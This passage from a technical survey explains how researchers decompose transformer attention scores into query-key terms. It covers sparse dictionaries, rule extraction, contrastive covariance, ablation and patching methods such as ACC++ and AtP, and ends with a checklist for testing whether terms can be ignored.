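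They trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys, each with 2,400 features, to reproduce the attention probabilities of a whole layer. Between 14 and 20 features per dictionary were active at a time. They then made a table with an entry for every query feature, key feature and head, about 69 million in all, and learned a mask that set as many entries as possible to zero while keeping the probabilities close to the originals. In the three layers they studied, the mask kept 25,000 to 51,000 entries, less than 0.1% of the total.

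That percentage overstates how sparse the table is, because between 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active. The remaining features account for only about 0.2 to 2.8 million entries, so the mask removed roughly 70% to 99% of the entries that could have mattered. The 25,000 pairs across 12 heads still average about 2,000 per head.

The model kept almost all of its performance when it used the reconstructed probabilities, although GPT-2 small loses little even when one layer's attention probabilities are wiped out. The plots of individual heads are better evidence, since the reconstructed attention looked very similar to the original. In two layer-10 heads, the same pair of features contributed most to attention on names, even though one head copies names and the other suppresses them. Another query feature, active on names' titles, also matched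 the name feature in the keys, so more than one query feature can lead the copying head to attend to a name.

Liu and Deng look for important pairs without training on attention. For each query feature, they apply softmax to its weight-based scores with all the key features. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten key features receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. They tested specialists on real text in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by removing them and measuring the change in attention. The change was typically 43 to 2,161 times as large as when they removed a similar non-specialist feature.

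So the method finds features that influence attention. The simulated probabilities are less informative, because the model's softmax compares positions, and each position contains many features at different strengths. Two features that compete in the simulation may be active on the same token, in which case their terms add together.

### Turning feature pairs into rules

A list of feature pairs doesn't show what a head does with the tokens it attends to. To find this out, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of the heads in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they looked for key features that both attract attention and activate the output feature. One rule, for example, is that a certain first-layer feature becomes active at "then" when "If" came earlier. They found that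 about 100 such rules are enough to describe most of the output features well, although the rules work less well in later layers.

The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish texts where a feature was most active from texts where it was completely inactive. The rules also did not take into account how strong each match was. A rule can therefore predict the output correctly even if its query-key term gives the wrong attention probabilities.

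The more important addition is that tokens compete for attention. An output feature for web addresses becomes active when "://" comes before "com", but not if "twitter" also appears, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the output. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. Of the texts that contain a rule's pattern, 5% to 25% also contain a distractor like "twitter". In the first layer, each added copy of a distractor, up to four, lowered the output feature's activity further. Friedman and colleagues also found a few features that count, such as one that is more active when "games" has appeared several times. A head that counts has to spread its attention, so its behavior can't be explained by looking at a single position.

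Someone who reads only the most active examples of a feature would probably miss the absence rules, since the distractor is missing from those examples. But each rule uses only one feature per token, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a second pair of features, for instance one that penalises distance, could cancel the first.

### Contrastive covariance

Lee and colleagues start from a property they already have in mind and look for the part of a head's queries and keys that represents it. They take a query $q$ and two keys. The key $k^+$ matches the query in that property, and $k^-$ doesn't, while other properties stay the same on average. Over many such examples, they compute

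$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^+)^\top\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^-)^\top\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^+-k^-)^\top\bigr].$$

Suppose a head has queries and keys with two entries. The first entry of the query is $z$, which is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is an unrelated number $w$ that averages zero. The matching key is $(3z, y)$ and the non-matching key is $(-3z, y)$. Their difference is $(6z, 0)$, so $y$ cancels. Averaging the products of the query's entries with the entries of this difference removes $w$ too, so the only nonzero entry of $\Delta C$ is the 6 in the top left corner.

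Singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that represent the property in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of directions, or rank, as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. In toy heads trained to look up items by two hidden properties, this gave the correct rank for both properties as long as the head had enough dimensions for them. With too few dimensions, the head mixed the two properties and the method could not separate them.

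$\Delta C$ is closely related to the contrasts that matter for softmax. The sum of its diagonal entries is the average of $q\cdot k^+-q\cdot k^-$, which is how much higher the matching key scores, before scaling. In the example that is 6. In terms of the singular vectors, the sum is

$$\sum_r \sigma_r\,(u_r\cdot v_r),$$

so a pair of directions with a large singular value adds nothing to the average contrast if $u_r$ and $v_r$ are perpendicular. A large singular value shows that the query and key vary together. It takes an intervention to show that the head uses this to decide where to attend.

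### Categories, order and words in Llama

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. For each of five categories, $\Delta C$ had rank one, which would make the match between a category's query and its items a single query-key term. But the experiment's design may partly explain this result. All the queries used for "fruits" ask for fruits, so they are probably similar. If they vary independently of the keys, $\Delta C$ is the average query times the average key difference, which has rank one however the head represents categories.

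A second experiment avoids this problem because the relevant part of the query varies. The prompts describe nine objects in nine boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and then ask which box holds one of them. A head could find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the word itself. To isolate order, the researchers shuffled the list but kept the objects and the question the same. To isolate the word, they compared the requested object's box with the box of an object requested in an altered prompt. Order usually had rank 2 or 3 and the word had rank 9 or 10, and these ranks didn't seem to depend on the number of objects.

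So one property can take up ten directions. An analyst would get about ten terms for the word match by counting each pair of directions separately, but only one by treating the whole subspace as one part.

Lee and colleagues tested the subspaces by swapping only the components inside a subspace between the correct box's key and another box's key. Swapping the order subspace or the word subspace alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. In the category heads, swapping the components along the five category directions also moved attention, but not all of it.

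Swapping a term between two positions reverses its contrast, which changes the difference between their scores more than removing the term does. Suppose the correct box's attention score is 6 higher than another box's, with 2.5 of the difference due to order, 2.5 to the word and 1 to other reasons. If no other position matters, the correct box's attention probability is 0.998.

| Intervention | Remaining lead | Probability of the correct box |
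|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 |
| Remove order | 3.5 | 0.971 |
| Swap order | 1 | 0.731 |
| Swap order and word | −4 | 0.018 |

The partial shift from one swap is therefore what we would expect if order and word both matter and neither is dominant.

Lee and colleagues also split the score itself, by dividing the query into an order part, a word part and a remainder. In the head they show, the word part contributes more than the order part, and a visible share of the score comes from the remainder. The split depends on which part is removed first. They remove order first, so anything the two subspaces share is counted as order. The score takes the dot product of each query part with the whole key, so the "order" contribution can include matches with key information unrelated to order. Some of the remainder's contribution may be equal for all boxes and cancel in softmax.

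### Feature splitting

The number of terms an analyst finds also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger sparse autoencoder often replaces one feature with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for "Aunt" might become one for aunts in novels and another for aunts in letters.

If only one of the new features is active in any given text, the term for that text stays about as large as before. However, the analyst would see different dominant terms in different texts and might conclude that the head makes several comparisons when it makes one. If the new features are near-copies that are active together, the term splits into smaller ones. For example, a term that favours one position over nine others by 6 gives that position a probability of 0.978 on its own. If the query feature and the key feature each split into three equal copies, that term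 becomes nine terms that each favour the position by 0.67. Each alone would give the position a probability of only 0.18, so no single term is dominant any more, although the head hasn't changed.

A head can also split what the analyst defined as one property into several. In the toy heads of Lee and colleagues, each hidden property had several independent coordinates, and a head with enough capacity matched each coordinate separately.

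Bushnaq and colleagues report that, as they expected, their weight pieces split less than the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. This suggests that splitting depends on the method as well as the model, though the comparison doesn't measure how much splitting affects query-key terms.

For autoencoder features, an analyst can add the terms of near-copies back together, but deciding which features belong in a group is hard. Similar directions in the residual stream aren't a reliable guide. Luger and colleagues returned to one of the heads that select answers to multiple-choice questions and found that it used entirely different features on other kinds of text, such as dialogue. Many of the key-side features were nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close to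 it.

If two features produce keys that point in the same direction, their terms rise and fall together for every query, so adding the terms loses nothing that affects attention. Grouping features by the keys they produce would therefore turn many small terms back into one. But such a group can be hard to interpret. Luger and colleagues' best description of this head was that it attends to content the model has marked as relevant, which they did not consider precise enough to test.

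## Testing whether the other terms can be ignored

An analyst can test directly whether the other terms matter, and the parts can be layer outputs, singular directions or features. If the model has already processed the prompt, the test needs only the table of terms and a second softmax. It gives an exact answer, whereas the margin bounds give a limit.

### Keeping one term and removing one term

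An analyst can test whether a term is sufficient by applying softmax to that term alone and comparing the result with the head's actual attention probabilities. Subtracting the term from every score and applying softmax to what is left tests whether the term is necessary. The second test matters for editing the model or predicting its behaviour on a prompt where the term is absent.

Both tests need the whole row of scores, with the normalization divisor held fixed. In the worked example with scores of 14.0, 9.0 and 8.5, the term pairing $b$ with $c$ is 8.0 at every position, so removing it from every score should leave the probabilities unchanged. But subtracting it only at position 1 would give scores of 6.0, 9.0 and 8.5, and the probability of position 1 would appear to fall from 0.989 to 0.03.

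Researchers run similar tests on whole components with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish noising from denoising. Noising copies activations from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt, to test which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, to test which are sufficient to restore it. They stress that neither result implies the other.

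*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) applies the same two tests to features on the indirect object task. It tests sufficiency by replacing a vector with its reconstruction from features, and necessity by replacing the reconstruction with its average while keeping the reconstruction error.

A term can pass the sufficiency test without being a complete explanation, because its value comes from the intact run and depends on what the earlier layers computed. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about denoising, where restoring one late component can restore the behaviour even when several earlier components were needed to produce its output.

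### What to put in place of a removed term

Setting a term to zero removes it. Replacing one side of the term with an average can have the same effect or almost none, depending on the side. Suppose the term pairs a query-side part $p$ with a key-side part $r_j$ at each position. If one average vector replaces every $r_j$, the term becomes equal across the row, and without rotary encoding softmax cancels it. If an average over many prompts replaces $p$, whatever the query contains in every prompt remains, and its contribution to the score can still differ between positions. In the models trained to find the largest number, the query side of the dominant term is almost constant. An average query would therefore leave the term nearly intact, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that it is unimportant to the head.

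Replacing a term with its value from another prompt removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of switching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that depend on which politician the prompt names, but misses any that only detect that the answer is a country. Likewise, if a term makes a head attend to names in general, taking its value from a sentence with different names in the same places will hardly change it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this kind of replacement to zeros and means because it lets the researcher vary one property and hold the others fixed. But because the other properties stay fixed, one altered prompt can't show that a term is irrelevant.

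For attention probabilities alone, zero is a reasonable default, because a row of equal scores means the head attends equally to every permitted position. The choice becomes harder once the altered attention feeds into later layers. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, cautions that zero ablation inherently puts a network into states it wouldn't normally reach.

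It helps to report results for more than one replacement. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried both zeros and means when looking for circuits, and reported whichever gave the smallest circuit for each model. This is a fair way to compare two models' best cases, but a component that is unnecessary under one replacement may be necessary under the other.

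### Redundant terms and terms that need each other

Suppose a head has 10 permitted positions, and two terms each add 7 more to the target's score than to every other position's score. Together they give the target a probability of 0.99999, and either one alone gives it 0.992. An analyst who removed them one at a time would therefore see almost no change and might conclude that neither matters, yet removing both drops the probability to 0.10.

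Suppose a head has 1,000 positions and two terms that each raise the target's score by 3 relative to every other position. Together they give the target an attention probability of 0.29, but either alone gives it only 0.02. Both terms are needed to reach 0.29, so an analyst who kept only one term at a time could miss both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such cases as logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs both, and an ADDER gate sums their separate contributions. They show that noising finds complete AND gates but misses parts of OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. A researcher can run both to sort the connections. Those that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. In their experiments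 on language models, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates linked paths for different functions that were all needed.

Query-key terms always add, and softmax makes their sum act like an OR gate or an AND gate depending on the competition from other positions. With a million positions instead of 10, the same two terms, each with a contrast of 7, would give the target an attention probability of 0.55 together, but only 0.001 if either acted alone. A pair that is redundant in a short text can therefore become jointly necessary in a very long one.

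Log-odds help reveal redundancy. Removing one of the redundant terms lowers the target's probability by only 0.008 but divides its odds by about 1,100. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences over probabilities for a similar reason. They also suggest measuring a head's attention directly when the aim is to find out what controls that head.

### Why gradients miss saturated attention

Removing terms one at a time takes little compute for a single score but a lot across a whole model. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, so running the model once for each isn't practical. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of changing an activation by multiplying the change by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This gives an estimate for every component from two forward passes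 and one backward pass.

The gradient of the target's attention probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.000007 in the redundant example, where the head is saturated. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a whole term is a larger one. The table compares the gradient with the actual loss from removing the term, and with integrated gradients, the method ACC++ uses to credit candidates as the scores grow from zero.

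| | Two contrasts of 7, 10 positions | Two contrasts of 3, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both terms | 0.99999 | 0.29 |
| Actual loss from removing one | 0.008 | 0.27 |
| Loss the gradient predicts | 0.00005 | 0.61 |
| Actual loss from removing both | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Credit per term from integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.14 |

In the saturated head, the gradient underestimates the effect of removing one term by a factor of more than 150. In the other head, it predicts that a probability of 0.29 will fall by 0.61, which is impossible.

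Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that saturation hid many important queries and keys from attribution patching in Pythia-12B. Their correction computes the softmax again with the changed query or key, and uses gradients only for the rest of the model:

$$\text{estimated effect}=\sum_k\bigl(A_{ik}^{\text{new}}-A_{ik}\bigr)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ik}},$$

where $L$ is the measure of the model's output. For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two extra forward passes. It greatly reduced the number of important components that the estimate missed.

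Gradient estimates can also miss a component when its direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, because a small error in either can then bring the estimated total close to zero. To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Finally, they replace random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be.

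Recomputing the softmax corrects for saturation but not for redundancy. In the saturated example, it would give 0.008, the true effect of removing one term, but wouldn't show that removing both lowers the probability by 0.90. Integrated gradients handle redundancy better because the growing scores pass through the range where the slope is large. The credits add up to the difference between the final probability and an equal share, and each redundant term gets 0.45. But the credits don't show how the terms combine. The redundant terms get about three times as much credit as the jointly necessary ones, although removing one redundant term lowers the probability far less.

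### How ACC++ removes terms

ACC++, the circuit-tracing method from Franco and colleagues, combines integrated gradients with actual removal. Its candidates are pairs of an earlier component and one of the head's singular directions. For a head that attends strongly from one position to another, it works as follows:

1. It computes each candidate's contribution to the score at every permitted position.
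2. It ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, once, using the complete row of scores.
3. It removes the highest-ranked candidate, recomputes the softmax over the whole row, and repeats until the attention probability falls below a threshold.

The candidates that ACC++ removed are called signals. It searches the query and key sides separately. It removes a key-side candidate at every permitted position, because the same component also affects the competing scores. It then repeats the process for the earlier heads that supplied the signals, building a circuit for one prompt from a single forward pass.

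The threshold is $k/n$ for $n$ permitted positions, with $k$ between 1.5 and 2.5. For the final "to" in the sentence about Mary and John, $n$ is 14, so with $k=2.5$ the search would stop once the attention to "Mary" fell below 0.18. Franco and colleagues chose this range, which they acknowledge is a heuristic, because when attention probabilities are multiplied by $n$, their distribution bends there in the models they examined. A lower threshold gives larger circuits.

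The circuits are much smaller than those from the earlier method, which used relative attention. On the indirect object task, the average number of connections fell from about 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 354 to 147 in Pythia-160M. The new circuits match reference circuits from other studies about as well as the old ones did, so most of the dropped connections were probably unnecessary.

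Most signals use a single singular direction, but one attention decision can depend on several signals, so a single term doesn't necessarily explain the attention. In one GPT-2 small circuit, for a sentence where "Jack" comes before "Kelly" and later gives away a basketball, four heads write a signal at "Kelly" with the automated description "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the Name Mover Head L9H9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. Splitting the score by component therefore gives four key-side contributions to the same comparison.

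### Can people read the signals?

Franco and colleagues tested whether short descriptions fit the signals from 100 prompts. For each signal, a language model read the 40 text excerpts where the signal scored highest and wrote a description. A language model acting as judge then decided which excerpts the description fitted, out of 20 top-scoring excerpts and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted significantly more of the top excerpts than of the random ones. 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

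This test is fairly lenient. The 20 top excerpts were among the 40 used to write the description, so the test doesn't measure how well the description predicts new examples. Franco and colleagues present it as a way to separate signals from noise, not as a full measure of the descriptions' quality. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in the largest of the three models failed.

### What greedy removal does not prove

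When ACC++ stops, it has found a set of candidates whose joint removal eliminates most of the attention. A smaller set may do the same. Franco and colleagues say that finding the exact smallest set is challenging, and their ranking stays fixed even though each removal changes how much the remaining candidates matter.

The set may also be insufficient to reproduce the attention. Take an invented head with 14 positions, including one "Mary" and one "John". A name term adds 5 to both names, and a suppressing term subtracts 5 from "John":

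| | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.92 |
| Name term only | 0.48 |
| Suppressing term only | 0.08 |

Integrated gradients assign 0.78 to the name term and only 0.07 to the suppressing term, because the suppressing term keeps "John" level with the ordinary words throughout the calculation, so "John" never competes strongly with "Mary". Greedy removal starts with the name term, the probability drops to 0.08, and the search stops without listing the term that decides between "Mary" and "John". ACC++ does find suppressing signals in GPT-2 small, so this won't always happen, but an analyst can't assume that every unlisted term is irrelevant. Recomputing the softmax with only the listed terms would immediately show that a term that matters is missing.

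A result on one set of prompts may not carry over to others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an ablation supports a claim about what that change does to the measured behaviour on the prompts tested. It doesn't establish that the ablated part is the mechanism, since other explanations may fit the same result. With a single row of scores, the effect of removing a term is simple arithmetic, so there is little doubt about that prompt, but it is less clear what the term represents and whether it matters on other prompts. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found clearly different circuits for the same task depending on which name came first.

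### Effects on attention and effects on output

Later heads can't affect a head's attention probabilities, because the head computes them before any later layer runs. But they can compensate in the model's output for a term removed from the head's score, just as they compensated when Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components make up for about 70% of a lost contribution, which would leave about 30% visible in the output.

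Compensation probably helps explain why Kamath and colleagues had to change features in so many heads on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. When they froze the attention probabilities of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Comparing a frozen run with an ordinary one therefore gives a rough measure of compensation through attention. The ordinary run better predicts what the model would do after an edit, because the other heads' attention probabilities can change in response.

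Compensation can also happen inside a single head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions with identical values. If an analyst removes one score, all the attention moves to the other position and the head's output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. If $g_k$ is the effect on the output of raising the attention probability at position $k$, the slope of the output with respect to the score at position $j$ is

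$$A_{ij}\sum_k A_{ik}\,(g_j-g_k).$$

The slope is close to zero when the positions that get most of the attention have similar effects on the output, even if the head isn't saturated. For example, if two such positions each have an attention probability of 0.5, the slope is close to zero even though $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

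Their solution flattens the softmax when computing gradients, which brings the estimate closer to the effect of changing several scores together. Combined with two other corrections, it averaged 2.13 on a benchmark of how faithfully circuits reproduce a model's behaviour, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. Most of that gain may come from the other corrections, since the flatter softmax usually made the least difference of the three in separate tests. Edin and colleagues also point out that the joint effect is the right quantity only if the change being studied would affect all the interacting scores.

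Another correction addresses a problem specific to products of queries and keys. If the same vector contributes to both, a gradient estimate counts its effect twice. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360. Dividing by two fixes this example, but it is too crude for a part that affects mainly the query or mainly the key.

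The results of Draye and colleagues suggest that much of a model's attention is unnecessary for its output. They trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on the number of connections that let information flow between positions. The retrained model used only 0.22% of the possible connections, and its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads. But the retrained model may work differently from the original, so these results don't show which of the original's terms could be ignored.

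Removing a feature from the residual stream can also change the output for reasons unrelated to attention scores, because it removes the feature from the head's values and every later layer as well as from the head's queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by changing features only inside the score computation. Franco and colleagues report that removing the signals they found changed performance on the indirect object task more than removing random signals did, while the affected vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. This shows that the signals affect the output, but not that every effect passes through the attention decision under study.

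### A checklist for leaving terms out

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, argues that strong evidence for a circuit needs several kinds of test: restoring it brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the result holds on new examples. An analyst who wants to ignore all but one query-key term can apply the same standard:

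1. Check that all the terms, including biases and errors, add up to the model's actual score at every permitted position.
2. Keep only the chosen term, recompute the whole row, and compare all the attention probabilities with the originals, including those of the strongest competitors.
3. Remove only the chosen term, and report the change in log-odds as well as in probability.
4. Remove groups of terms that looked unimportant one at a time.
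5. Repeat the tests with a different replacement value, and with random terms of similar size for comparison.
6. Use prompts that played no part in choosing the term, including longer ones and ones with stronger competitors.
7. For any claim about the model's output, change the term only inside the head's attention score, then run the rest of the model once with other heads' attention frozen and once without.
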